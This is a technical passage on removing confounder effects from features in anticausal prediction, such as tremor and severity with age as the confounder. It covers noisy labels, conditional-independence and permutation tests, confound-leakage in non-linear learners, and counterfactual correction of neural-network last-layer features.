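### Noisy labels

The regression also relies on accurate severity ratings in the training data. Suppose doctors record severity with random error, unrelated to the patient's age or true condition. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, give the factor by which such an error shrinks a regressor's coefficient when the regression also contains covariates. Here the noisy regressor is severity and the covariate is age, so the factor is

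λ = Var(Y | A) / (Var(Y | A) + Var(error))

where Var(Y | A) is the variance of severity among patients of the same age, 0.64 in the example. The regression still has to reproduce the tremor's correlation of 0.7 with age, so the age coefficient absorbs whatever the severity coefficient loses:

estimated γ_XA = γ_XA + (1 − λ)·γ_XY·γ_YA

| Variance of the rating error | Coefficient on severity | Coefficient on age | Covariance of corrected tremor with true severity | Mean squared error at hospital 1 |
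|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.583 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.709 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.799 |

In the last row the ratings are uninformative, so severity drops out of the regression and the method becomes residualization. The rows in between show results from a mixture of the two methods. Adding patients would not help, because the table is already calculated for an unlimited number.

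The noise in severity introduces bias only at the correction step. When the analyst then trains the predictor on the corrected tremors, severity is the outcome, and random error in it makes the slope less precise but does not bias it.

If two doctors rate each patient independently, the analyst can correct the bias. Jerzak and Jessee propose such a correction for traits that researchers can only measure indirectly, such as political knowledge. They build two scores from separate sets of questions and use the correlation between the scores to estimate the error. In the second row of the table, two ratings of the same patient would have a correlation of 0.8, which implies an error variance of 0.25 and λ = 0.72. Dividing 0.36 by 0.72 recovers the severity coefficient of 0.5, and the age coefficient is then 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.

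This works only if the doctors' errors are independent of each other and of age. If both doctors tend to rate older patients as more ill, by 0.2 for each standard deviation of age, both ratings will contain the same error. The regression then underestimates the age coefficient as 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, and the predictor learns to reproduce the biased ratings. For a diagnosis with two categories, the error cannot be independent of the truth, because a sick patient can only be mislabelled as healthy, so the formula for λ is only a rough guide.

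### Mismeasured confounders

Hospitals record age accurately, but other confounders, such as diet or head motion in a scanner, are harder to measure. Random error in measuring a confounder shrinks its estimated coefficient. If the recorded value of A had an error variance of 0.25, the regression would estimate 0.29 instead of 0.4. The correction would then leave 0.11·A in the tremor and add some of the measurement error to it.

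Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, derive how much spurious association remains between two variables that share a confounder but do not affect each other. They express the quality of the confounder's measurement as its reliability, the share of its variance that comes from the true value. If the confounder has a correlation of 0.6 with each variable, their formula gives these partial correlations after adjustment:

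| Reliability | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.36 |

Reliability can be very low in practice. Zoh and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which people's reports of what they ate explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in their true energy intake.

These leftover associations are easier to mistake for real effects in a large dataset. In a sample of 1,000, a remaining correlation of 0.10 would usually be statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found false-positive rates that approached 100 per cent in some cases and were highest in large samples with moderately reliable measurements. This seemed to imply that measuring a confounder poorly could be worse than measuring it uselessly. Zoh and colleagues trace the pattern to the assumption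 that the confounder and the exposure are measured equally reliably. If both measurements are useless, the measured exposure cannot show a spurious association with anything. When only the confounder's reliability varies, measuring it better always leaves less spurious association.

Simulations with neural networks are consistent with this. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* added increasing amounts of noise to a confounder and found that the bias rose from near zero to that of an unadjusted network, but no higher. Enlarging the training set did not change the bias at any noise level.

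### Choosing the confounders

For estimates of treatment effects, *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026) warns against adjusting for everything in the records to avoid unmeasured confounders, because some of the recorded variables are consequences of the treatment. In an anticausal prediction task, the corresponding mistake is to adjust for a consequence of the disease.

Chaibub Neto's definition of a confounder does not rule out this mistake, because a mediator can also meet it. Suppose severe disease causes muscle loss, and muscle loss strengthens the tremor. Muscle loss then meets the definition, because one active path leads from it to the tremor without passing through severity, and another leads from it to severity without passing through the tremor. Chaibub Neto treats mediators separately, but to identify them an analyst has to know that the disease causes them.

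Suppose that severity has a total effect of 0.5 on the tremor, that 0.3 of this effect runs through muscle loss, and that muscle loss has a correlation of 0.8 with severity. If the analyst lists muscle loss as a confounder, the correction subtracts the contribution of muscle loss and leaves only the direct effect of 0.2. The corrected tremor then explains 12 per cent of the variance in severity instead of 42 per cent.

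Subtracting a collider, a variable that both severity and the tremor influence, can do even more damage. Suppose visits to a tremor clinic rise by 0.5 with each unit of corrected tremor and each unit of severity, plus noise with a variance of 0.25. A regression of the tremor on severity and visits gives visits a coefficient of 0.52, although they have no effect on the tremor. Subtracting that multiple of visits reduces the covariance with severity from 0.5 to 0.11. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that the bias from adjusting for a collider is generally greater when the two variables affect it directly than when they affect it through other variables.

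Other additions are harmless or useful. If severity influences a variable that has no further connection to the tremor, such as the number of blood tests, that variable gets a coefficient near zero because severity is already in the regression. Subtracting the effect of a variable that influences only the tremor, such as room temperature, removes noise, even though the variable is not a confounder. If temperature accounts for 0.15 of the noise variance of 0.35, correcting for it raises the explained share of severity from 42 to 56 per cent.

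Data alone cannot show which of these types a variable is. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* notes that when an estimate shrinks after adjustment, the added variable could be a confounder, a mediator, a collider or none of these. Automated selection has the same limitation. In *Double machine learning and automated confounder selection*, Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2023) examined a popular method that uses machine learning to choose among many covariates when estimating a causal effect. They found it very sensitive to including just a few unsuitable covariates.

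*Using causal frameworks to reduce bias in observational TB research* uses patient data to compare ways of choosing covariates when estimating how much HIV lowers the chance of successful treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. The estimated reduction was 31 per cent in a model with covariates chosen from a causal diagram, and 22 and 20 per cent in two models with covariates chosen from the data. The paper attributes the difference to adjustment for consequences of HIV, such as anaemia and low body weight. This is plausible, but the model with the lowest estimate also left out some confounders, and all three estimates were imprecise. The confidence interval for the 31 per cent estimate ran from 2 to 59 per cent.

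In *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, Sinha and Raamana (2025) simulated data, residualized the features on various sets of covariates, and measured the confounding bias that remained in a random forest, a learner that combines many decision trees. Adjusting for inappropriate covariates, or even for a true confounder, could increase the bias. Adjusting for a proxy of a confounder did not necessarily reduce it.

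This last result is possible because the biases from two confounders can cancel. Suppose the true covariance between tremor and severity is 0.5, age adds 0.24, and a second confounder subtracts 0.20. The observed covariance is then 0.54, close to the true value. If an analyst removes age's contribution perfectly but ignores the other confounder, the covariance falls to 0.30. Sinha and Raamana therefore recommend measuring the bias for whole sets of covariates instead of judging each one separately.

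Their evidence comes from residualization and a non-linear learner, so the effects may differ in size with counterfactual features. The cancellation also applies to counterfactual features, because it depends only on which confounders the analyst leaves out.

### Many features and few patients

The correction fits a separate regression for each feature, so an analyst can use it with 400,000 voxels and 100 patients. Each regression estimates only an intercept and the coefficients for severity and the confounders. But each also has a small error, and these errors can add up in a predictor that combines many features.

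The errors add up because they are related to each feature's apparent association with severity. Suppose a feature is pure noise but, by chance, appears to rise with severity in the training data. Since age and severity rise together, the regression tends to compensate with a negative coefficient for age. Correcting a new patient's value then adds a small multiple of age to the feature. The predictor gives the feature a positive weight because of the same chance association, so the prediction rises with age. If the feature instead appears to fall with severity, it gets a negative weight and a positive age coefficient, so the prediction again rises with age.

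For example, take 1,000 independent features of pure noise and 100 training patients, with the usual correlation of 0.6 between age and severity. Let the predictor weight each corrected feature by its covariance with severity in the training data, which is roughly what a linear model does under a heavy penalty on large weights. In new patients, the expected age term in the prediction is

r·p / (n·(1 − r²)) = 0.6 × 1,000 / 64 = 9.4

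for p features with a noise variance of 1, while the noise in the prediction has a standard deviation of 4.0. The prediction therefore has a correlation of about 0.92 with age and, through age, of about 0.55 with severity, even though no feature contained any information about either. With 10,000 training patients the correlation with age would still be 0.23.

Residualization does not have this bias because it leaves severity out of the regression. In the same example, its expected age term is zero. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, but the loss of real signal from residualization does not, so the better method can depend on the number of patients per feature.

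Splitting the sample does not solve the problem. If the analyst estimates the age coefficients on one half of the patients and trains the predictor on the other half, errors in the coefficients leave some information about age in the training features, and the predictor learns to use it because age predicts severity. Reducing the number of features before the correction helps, as does estimating the age coefficients from a larger dataset.

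## Testing whether the confounder's influence has gone

Nobody records the tremor that patients would have had if age did not affect it, so an analyst cannot compare the corrected tremor with it. But a successful correction produces a particular pattern of associations between predictions, age and severity, which the analyst can check for in ordinary data. In *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) derive this pattern from the causal diagram.

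### The pattern in the causal diagram

A trained predictor computes each prediction, R, from the patient's features alone. This adds an arrow from the features to R in the diagram. With recorded tremors, age is connected to the prediction by two paths, A → X → R and a longer one through severity. Correcting the tremor removes the arrow from age to tremor and leaves only the path through severity. Holding severity fixed blocks that path. After a successful correction, predictions should therefore still be associated with age overall, but be independent of age among equally ill patients.

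Going from the observed pattern back to the diagram takes one more assumption, called faithfulness: influences along different paths do not cancel exactly.

The test requires patients whom the analyst did not use to estimate the correction. In the training data, least squares makes the residual W exactly uncorrelated with age and severity, so a linear predictor passes the test on those data even if the estimated coefficients are far from the true values.

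Matching and weighting aim to make age and severity unrelated, so the analyst instead tests whether any association between them remains. Predictions will still depend on age at fixed severity, because the tremor itself varies with age.

### Partial correlations in the tremor example

The simplest version of the test uses a partial correlation:

1. Compute predictions for held-out patients.
2. Regress the predictions on severity and keep the residuals.
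3. Regress age on severity and keep the residuals.
4. Correlate the two sets of residuals, and test whether the correlation differs from zero.

The ordinary correlations give the same number directly:

r(R, A | Y) = (r_RA − r_RY·r_AY) / √((1 − r_RY²)·(1 − r_AY²))

For the recorded tremor at hospital 1, this is (0.70 − 0.74 × 0.6) / √(0.452 × 0.64) = 0.48. A linear predictor with one feature has the same correlations as the feature itself, so the formula applies to all three versions of the tremor:

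| Correlation of the prediction with | Recorded | Residualized | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| severity | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| age | 0.70 | 0 | 0.39 |
| age, at fixed severity | 0.48 | −0.38 | 0 |
| severity, at fixed age | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Only the counterfactual tremor passes. Chaibub Neto and colleagues expected successful residualization to produce the same pattern, but it does not (−0.38), even when the data are perfectly linear. The last row, which shows whether a prediction contains anything beyond age, is the same for all three because they differ only by a multiple of age.

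In a small sample, passing the test is only weak evidence that the confounder's influence has gone. If the analyst underestimates the age coefficient as 0.3, the corrected tremor still contains 0.1·A and the partial correlation is 0.13. With 100 held-out patients, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect this only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 430 patients.

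### Mistakes that pass the test

The test cannot check the causal assumptions behind the correction. In a large sample from the training population, least squares makes the partial correlation zero for a linear predictor, whatever the true causal structure. In the toxin example, where exposure causes the illness, subtracting 0.4·A passes the test even though it is the wrong amount. Subtracting the correct amount, 0.7·A, gives a partial correlation of −0.38. A correction biased by an unmeasured confounder also passes.

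Noisy labels are just as hard to detect. Rating errors with a variance of 0.25 raise the estimated age coefficient to 0.48. Tremor corrected with this wrong coefficient passes the test because the test uses the same noisy ratings, while tremor corrected with the true coefficient fails, with a partial correlation of 0.11.

The test can detect chance error in the coefficients, relationships that the regression missed, and changes in a new population. At a hospital whose accelerometer raises the age coefficient to 0.6, for example, the partial correlation would be 0.26. Detecting this change requires some patients at that hospital whose severity is known.

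### Why the confounder may remain predictable

In an anticausal task where age and severity are associated, features can still predict age after a successful correction, because they carry information about severity. Even a perfect prediction of severity has a correlation of 0.6 with age. Training a second model to predict age from the corrected features, and accepting the correction if that model does no better than chance, is therefore the wrong test. It would reject the counterfactual tremor, which explains 15 per cent of the variance in age, all of it through severity, and accept the residualized tremor.

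Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, also points out that a model that makes no use of the confounder can still give predictions associated with it. Trying to predict age is a sensible check only among patients with the same severity, or in a test set where age and severity are unrelated.

Another experiment by Veitch and colleagues compared the two criteria. The task was to decide whether a second sentence contradicts a first, follows from it, or does neither. The task is anticausal because people wrote the second sentence to fit an assigned label. They often used words such as "not" in contradictions, so a model can use negation as a shortcut. Penalising dependence on negation within each label greatly improved accuracy in the group of sentences where the model did worst, while penalising overall dependence gave no improvement over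 an ordinary model.

### Shuffling labels within levels of the confounder

An earlier test compares the predictor with others trained on shuffled labels. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, uses restricted permutations, which shuffle labels only among people with the same value of the confounder. If the confounder is sex, the analyst shuffles women's diagnoses among women and men's among men. The analyst shuffles the labels in both the training and the test set, trains a new predictor, records its accuracy, and repeats this many times.

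Shuffling this way preserves the confounder's association with the labels and with the features, but destroys any other link between features and labels. If the real predictor beats nearly all the shuffled ones, it has learned something beyond the confounder. Chaibub Neto also used the average accuracy of the shuffled predictors to measure how much the real predictor had learned from the confounder.

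In one simulation, the confounder had a correlation of 0.8 with the disease, and both affected the features. The real predictor had an AUROC of about 0.98, compared with about 0.9 for the shuffled predictors, so the real predictor had learned about the disease despite heavy confounding. In another simulation, the disease had no effect on the features. The real predictor still had an AUROC of about 0.75, but this was within the range of the shuffled predictors (p = 0.59). A continuous confounder such as age has to be divided into groups, and groups that are too wide hide some of the confounding.

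A year later, Chaibub Neto and colleagues showed that the average is a biased measure of confounding. For a linear association, the covariance that remains after shuffling is, on average,

Cov(X, A)·Cov(Y, A) / Var(A)

In the tremor example this is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, although the spurious association is only 0.24. Old patients have stronger tremors partly because they are sicker, and shuffling severity among old patients preserves that difference between age groups, which adds the extra 0.18. The measure would be 0.18 even if age had no direct effect on tremor. Subtracting 0.42 from the total of 0.74 leaves 0.32, which equals the covariance of the residualized tremor with severity.

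Restricted permutations show no confounding in the residualized tremor features and 0.18 in the counterfactual ones, so they favour the residualized features, as did the attempt to predict age. They require retraining the predictor for every shuffle, whereas the conditional-independence test needs only its predictions. The method is still used, for example by Sinha and Raamana to measure confounding bias in their comparison of covariate sets.

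### Where linear tests mislead

A partial correlation of zero rules out only a linear association. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore start with Spearman correlations, which use ranks and detect any steadily rising or falling relationship. If these find nothing, they turn to distance correlation, which is zero only when two variables are fully independent. (Its partial version is only an approximate test of conditional independence.)

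This second step mattered when they trained random forests to recognise Parkinson's disease in 3,944 participants of the mPower study, with age as the confounder. In a few of the 30 random splits of the data, the rank test detected no association between age and diagnosis after weighting, but distance correlation detected one in every split. The weighting had therefore not fully balanced the data.

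Linear tests can also raise false alarms. Spisak simulated predictions that depended on the confounder only through the outcome, and found that partial Spearman correlations flagged too many of them as confounded when the relationships were slightly non-normal or curved. Spisak's alternative, the partial confounder test, works as follows:

1. Model how the confounder depends on the outcome, allowing for curved relationships.
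2. Shuffle the confounder values among cases many times, favouring exchanges that are plausible under this model, so that the shuffled values keep their association with the outcome.
3. Compute R² between the predictions and the confounder, for the real values and for each shuffled version.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled versions with an R² at least as large as the real one.

With 1,000 cases, Spisak's test detected a confounder at least 94 per cent of the time when the confounder was responsible for about 4 per cent of the variance in predictions. It kept false alarms at the intended rate except under extreme non-normality. Some assumption is unavoidable, because Shah and Peters proved that no test of conditional independence that is valid for all distributions can detect dependence. Spisak's test makes an assumption about the confounder and the outcome, but none about the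 predictions.

Spisak applied the test to models that predicted intelligence or autism from brain activity. Without adjustment, all four combinations of model and confounder showed bias (p < 0.0001). After residualization, the p-values were 1.0, 0.95, 1.0 and 0.51.

P-values so close to 1 may indicate overcorrection. The residualized tremor has an R² of 0 with age, but shuffled ages that keep their correlation with severity would have an R² of about 0.07 with the predictions. Nearly every shuffle would therefore give a higher R² than the real ages, so the p-value would be close to 1 despite the partial correlation of −0.38. The test as defined detects only excess association with the confounder, so an analyst should also check the sign and size of the partial correlation.

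Spisak also describes a full confounder test, which checks whether predictions relate to the outcome at all once the confounder is held fixed. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study of UK Biobank data, uses both tests.

### Confound-leakage

In the mPower experiment, the random forests had a higher AUROC after residualization than without any adjustment, but their predictions still depended on age among people with the same diagnosis. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that the four features that were least important before residualization became the four most important afterwards, and that these four had the strongest non-linear association with age.

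One of them was a binary feature, which can reveal age even after adjustment. Suppose 10 per cent of people have a value of 1, the rest have 0, and the regression on age has a slope of 0.02. Among people with a 0, someone of average age gets a residual of −0.10 and someone a standard deviation older gets −0.12. For these 90 per cent of people, the adjusted feature is an exact linear function of age. Its overall correlation with age is zero because the other 10 per cent offset this relationship. A decision tree can separate the two groups with one split, which a linear learner cannot do.

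Hamdan and colleagues named this problem confound-leakage and studied it systematically. In their most extreme test, they treated the outcome itself as the confounder and regressed every feature on it. Proper removal should make prediction harder. Across ten public datasets, it did so for linear models, but accuracy rose for non-linear ones:

| Learner | Datasets with better predictions after removal |
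|---|---|
| Decision tree | 8 of 10 |
| Random forest | 7 of 10 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 7 of 10 |
| Support vector machine with a non-linear kernel | 5 of 10 |

Better predictions could also mean that removal had uncovered a real signal. To distinguish the two explanations, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the cases before the regression, which destroyed any real signal. In data on whether bank customers would open a term deposit, removal raised a small decision tree's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.98. With shuffled features, it rose from 0.48 to 0.99, so the regression must have added the predictive information to the features.

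No real confounder is identical to the outcome, so Hamdan and colleagues also simulated confounders whose correlation with the outcome ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Random forests showed signs of leakage in five of the ten datasets for at least one of these correlations.

They identify two mechanisms. The first is limited precision, as in the binary feature above. Removing the outcome from two such features in a heart disease dataset shrank a decision tree from 117 nodes to 5 and raised its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.99. Rounding alone can also make a feature predictive after the outcome has been removed from it. When they removed a random outcome from an unrelated feature, the feature remained useless for prediction, but once rounded to one digit it explained 70 per cent of the outcome's variance.

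The second mechanism is a skewed or otherwise non-normal distribution. Regression on a binary confounder gives both groups the same mean, but if their distributions differ in shape, a tree can still tell them apart. The leak grows with the number of features. After a random outcome was removed from 100 skewed features unrelated to it, a random forest could use those features to explain 23 per cent of the outcome's variance, compared with none for 100 normally distributed features.

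In their clinical example, Hamdan and colleagues used a random forest to classify attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in 126 people. When they removed the influence of age, sex, education and a depression score, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing depression alone raised it to 0.91, and even with shuffled features it was 0.84. A clinic using this model would partly be diagnosing ADHD from depression, whose influence the removal was meant to eliminate.

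Hamdan and colleagues fitted the regressions only on training data, so this differs from the usual mistake of letting test data into the fitting. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* reports that, for covariate regression, that mistake slightly lowered performance.

Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*. They recorded 231 healthy people speaking, extracted 264 features of pitch, loudness and rhythm, and tried to use random forests to predict 66 measures of executive function. After they regressed out sex, age and education, the models predicted only two measures reasonably well: the times for the two parts of the Trail Making Test, in which people connect circles in order as fast as they can. The models explained 26 and 21 per cent of the variance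 in these times.

These results agreed with earlier research linking speech to mental flexibility, and Kuhles and colleagues describe how they could have written them up as a finding. But predictions were worse without the confounder removal. The researchers then shuffled the features 1,000 times. Shuffled features did at least as well as the real ones in 20 per cent of runs for the first part of the test, but in only 1.7 per cent for the second, so speech probably did contribute to the second prediction. The evidence for leakage is less direct than in the ADHD data because the differences in accuracy were fairly small, but it shows how easily leakage can go unnoticed when a finding is plausible.

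### Are counterfactual features exposed too?

Chaibub Neto's counterfactual correction probably also lets non-linear learners recover the confounder, although none of these experiments used it. It too subtracts a multiple of the confounder, and subtracting any non-zero multiple of age from a binary feature turns its zeros into multiples of age. A random forest could then use age as if it were a second input, and using age as an input made the linear tremor predictor unstable.

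The most direct evidence comes from a variant in the ADHD study, in which Hamdan and colleagues fitted the regressions on healthy people only. In the linear model, this estimates the same coefficient as the counterfactual method. The AUROC still rose, to 0.83, and with shuffled features it rose from 0.51 to 0.79. Part of this increase may have come from chance error in thousands of coefficients estimated from a few dozen people, rather than from the two mechanisms above.

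The leak comes from using a linear equation for a binary feature. Such a feature cannot take the value −0.02, so no patient could have had this "counterfactual" value. If the equation is right and W is independent of age and severity, X_c contains no information about age beyond what can be inferred from severity.

Residualization does not guarantee this when the outcome is a binary diagnosis. Even if the equation for the tremor is correct, X_r then contains the diagnosis minus a multiple of age, which has the same flaw as a residualized binary feature. Counterfactual features should therefore leak in fewer situations than residualized ones.

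Testing the final predictions can catch leftover confounding, as it did in mPower, but testing each corrected feature for correlation with the confounder would miss it. Partial correlations also revealed leftover confounding in Chaibub Neto's non-linear simulations. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models* (Chaibub Neto, 2020) reports partial correlations near zero for corrected features of coloured digits.

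Shuffling the features before the correction should also work for the counterfactual method. It would also expose the small-sample bias in the age coefficients, since that bias too makes pure noise predict severity. But the test can miss a leak. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, removing a binary confounder raised the explained variance from 29 to 42 per cent, yet ordinary shuffling showed no leak. The leak depended on how the feature's distribution differed between the confounder's two groups, and it appeared only when they shuffled within each group.

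## Non-linear data and features learned by neural networks

The linear correction assumes that each extra year of age adds the same amount to every patient's tremor. If the effect of age is curved, or depends on how ill the patient is, the correction removes the wrong amount. Images are even harder to correct because neither age nor disease changes a given pixel by a fixed amount.

### What the wrong curve leaves behind

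Suppose tremor is strongest in the youngest and oldest patients, and their disease is also the most severe. Let Q = (A² − 1)/√2, which is high at both ends of the age range. If ages are normally distributed, Q has mean 0 and variance 1, so it can take the place of age in the running example:

X = 0.4·Q + 0.5·Y + W

Y = 0.6·Q + noise

The best straight line through a U-shaped relationship is flat, so age has no linear correlation with tremor or severity. A regression of tremor on age and severity gives age a coefficient of 0 and severity a coefficient of 0.74 instead of 0.5. The severity term includes part of Q's effect, and the residual contains the rest. The method adds both back, so the "corrected" tremor is identical to the recorded one. The partial correlation between tremor and age is also zero, so the simplest conditional-independence test would not detect the failure.

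Additive models replace each straight line with a smooth curve estimated from the data:

X = μ + f_A(A) + f_Y(Y) + U

The corrected feature is X − f̂_A(A). For a new patient, the analyst subtracts the curve's value at the patient's age, so the correction still does not require knowing the patient's severity. In the example, the correction subtracts 0.85 from the tremor of anyone two standard deviations above or below the average age.

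As in the original example, removing the confounder's effect raises the mean squared error from 0.45 to 0.58 at hospital 1 but lowers it from 0.90 to 0.58 at hospital 2 if the link between Q and severity is reversed there.

Chaibub Neto's non-linear regression simulations had a similar structure, because the squared confounders affected both the features and the outcome. The average value of each confounder varied between −3 and 3 across simulations. A straight line fits the square better when this average is further from 0, because a parabola is almost straight far from its lowest point. If the confounder has a standard deviation of 1, a straight line explains 95 per cent of the variance in its square when the average is 3, 67 per cent when it is 1, and none when it is 0.

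The partial correlations between predictions and confounders varied widely after the linear correction, but were concentrated around zero after an additive one. (An ordinary partial correlation would have been close to zero in both cases, so the measure was presumably one that responds to curved relationships, such as a rank correlation.)

The two corrections gave similar prediction errors when the true relationships were linear. When the relationships were squared, the additive correction gave larger errors because it removed confounding that had helped prediction in the unchanged test population.

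### Effects that depend on the outcome

Additive models still assume that the confounder's effect does not depend on the outcome. Chaibub Neto acknowledges this and suggests testing the predictions to decide whether an even more flexible model is needed. But a more flexible model does not solve the problem if the confounder and the outcome interact.

Suppose old age adds 1 to the tremor of sick people and nothing to that of healthy people. The right amount to subtract from an old person's tremor is 1 or 0, depending on the diagnosis that the predictor is supposed to find. The correction is the same for both diagnoses only when the effects of age and diagnosis are additive. If the four combinations of age group and diagnosis are equally common, an additive regression subtracts 0.5 from every old person's tremor. This leaves half the age effect in sick people and creates an opposite effect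 in healthy people.

The same problem limits Chaibub Neto's non-linear classification simulations, which contained only interactions. Their accuracy was measured in an unchanged population, so the results do not show whether either method removed the confounding.

### Correcting the last layer of a network

For images, Chaibub Neto avoids modelling how the confounder affects the pixels and instead corrects features that a neural network has computed from them:

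1. Train a network to classify the images in the ordinary way.
2. Pass every training and test image through it, and record the values in the last layer before the output.
3. Treat each value as a feature. Regress it on the label and the confounder in the training data, and subtract the confounder term from the training and test values.
4. Train a logistic regression on the corrected training values, and use it to classify the test images.

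The network needs no retraining. The Parkinson's study also applied the linear correction to features from a network.

A classifier's output layer usually applies the softmax function to weighted sums of the last hidden layer's values to produce class probabilities, which amounts to a logistic regression on those values. If the network is accurate, this regression fits well, so the values must be close to linearly related to the labels even if the pixels are not. Chaibub Neto calls this the network's "linear modeling step" and concludes that linear models can remove confounding from these learned features.

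A good fit to the labels does not guarantee an accurate correction, because logistic regression models how the label depends on the features, while the correction requires a model of how each feature depends on the label and the confounder. If the label and the confounder each have only two values, curvature is impossible because a straight line fits any two averages, but the confounder can still shift a feature by different amounts in the two classes.

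For example, many network units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit's input is 2 for class 1 and −2 for class 0, plus 1 if the image is red and minus 1 if it is green:

| Unit's output | Red | Green | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, recorded | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Class 0, recorded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 1, corrected | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Class 0, corrected | −1 | 0 | −1 |

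A threshold of 0.5 separates the recorded classes perfectly, but colour matters only in class 1. If the classes are equally common and colour matches class equally often in both, an additive regression estimates a colour effect of 1. Subtracting this estimate leaves equal and opposite colour differences in the two classes. The differences cancel in a partial correlation, so an analyst should also test each class separately.

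The correction also requires training images and new images to have similar features, given their label and confounder. Chaibub Neto argues that they will if P(pixels | A, Y) is stable, because the same network processes all of them. But the network is fitted to the training images, which can make their features systematically different from those of new images. In an extreme case called neural collapse, all training images of a class have nearly the same last-layer values. The regression would then find no colour effect to subtract, although colour could still affect the features of new images.

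*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found no strong evidence of neural collapse on four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training. An analyst can avoid the risk by estimating the confounder's coefficients on images that weren't used to train the network.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Chaibub Neto tested the last-layer correction on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. In the training set, 98 per cent of images had the colour that matched their class, green for low digits and red for high ones. The six test sets had 98, 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent agreement between colour and class, so the association was absent in the fourth set and reversed in the last two.

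The network was convolutional, a type designed for images, and its last layer before the output had 16 units. Chaibub Neto compared three approaches, repeating the experiment 100 times with new random colourings:

- No adjustment.
- Rebalancing, in which a new network learned from data with equal numbers of each combination of class and colour. The two rare combinations had only 600 images each, so Chaibub Neto added 24 randomly rotated copies of every such image and dropped some images from the common combinations.
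- The counterfactual correction, applied to the 16 features of both training and test images.

When the test set had the same 98 per cent agreement as the training set, the unadjusted classifier was more accurate than the corrected one, because colour was a useful clue. The unadjusted classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the agreement weakened, while the corrected classifier remained accurate on all six test sets. Rebalancing worked better than making no adjustment, but under the stronger shifts it lost considerably more accuracy than the correction did.

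Chaibub Neto also measured the partial correlation between the predicted probability and colour, holding the class fixed. In all six test sets it was close to zero with the correction and far from zero without adjustment.

Chaibub Neto says the correction outperforms rebalancing because rebalancing adjusts only the training data and leaves colour in the test features. But part of the gap may arise because half of the rebalanced training set came from just 1,200 original images, so the network saw few distinct shapes in the unusual colours. The experiment also suited the correction, since colour had two exactly known values and affected every image in the same simple way, whereas the backgrounds of photographs vary far more.

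Strictly speaking, colour was a mediator in this experiment, not a confounder, because Chaibub Neto chose each image's colour at random according to its class (Y → A → X). The formula is still X − γ̂_XA·A. Selection bias could have produced the same combinations of class and colour, and the regression would have given the same coefficient. The only difference is that the subtraction removes an indirect effect of the class instead of a spurious association.

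### Does the network still encode shape?

The correction cannot restore information that the network has discarded. Colour alone gives 98 per cent accuracy on the training images, so a network could classify them well while learning little about shape. Subtracting colour would then leave mostly noise. The corrected classifier's accuracy when colour was misleading shows that this network had learned shape.

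Research on last-layer retraining suggests that networks often learn useful features without fully using them in their predictions. This method refits only the output layer of a trained network, using held-out data. In the most effective version, the held-out data contain every combination of label and confounder equally often. If accuracy on the rare combinations improves, the information behind the improvement must already have been in the last hidden layer.

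Hill and colleagues studied such retraining on benchmarks including Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the background usually matches the bird. Retraining clearly improved accuracy in the worst-performing group only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. The retrained network then did about as well as one trained entirely on data with the better balance, so confounded training had not destroyed much of the relevant information. But these networks had already learned from large general collections of images or text before they saw the confounded data, an advantage that a network trained from scratch lacks.

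Chew and Wang (2026) found in *Deep Attention Reweighting* that the information can be present but mixed with the confounder. They joined photographs of objects to images of digits. The object determined the label, and the digit was correlated with the label. To measure how much a network relied on each part, they replaced that part with the corresponding part of another image and recorded how much the output changed.

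| Network | Share of the change due to the object |
|---|---|
| Trained without the correlation | 95.6% |
| Trained with the correlation | 69.9% |
| Last layer then retrained on balanced data | 81.6% |
| Pooling step replaced and retrained as well | 95.2% |

The pooling step averages each feature map over all positions in the image. Objects and digits activated the same maps at different positions, so averaging mixed their activations. Chew and Wang replaced the average with learned weights that depend on the image. This probably would not help with coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

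Mixing should be less of a problem for the counterfactual correction than for retraining, which can only change how the output layer weights the mixed units. The correction uses the recorded confounder to estimate the confounder's average contribution to each unit and subtract it. But this does not remove variation within a recorded category, such as different ways of writing a 7, so that variation remains in the features as noise.

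A classifier may also fail to use useful information in the last layer. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights favours directions in which the features vary a lot. Using a direction with variance λ incurs a penalty proportional to v²/λ, where v is the direction's weight after rescaling to unit variance. A spurious feature with high variance therefore incurs little penalty.

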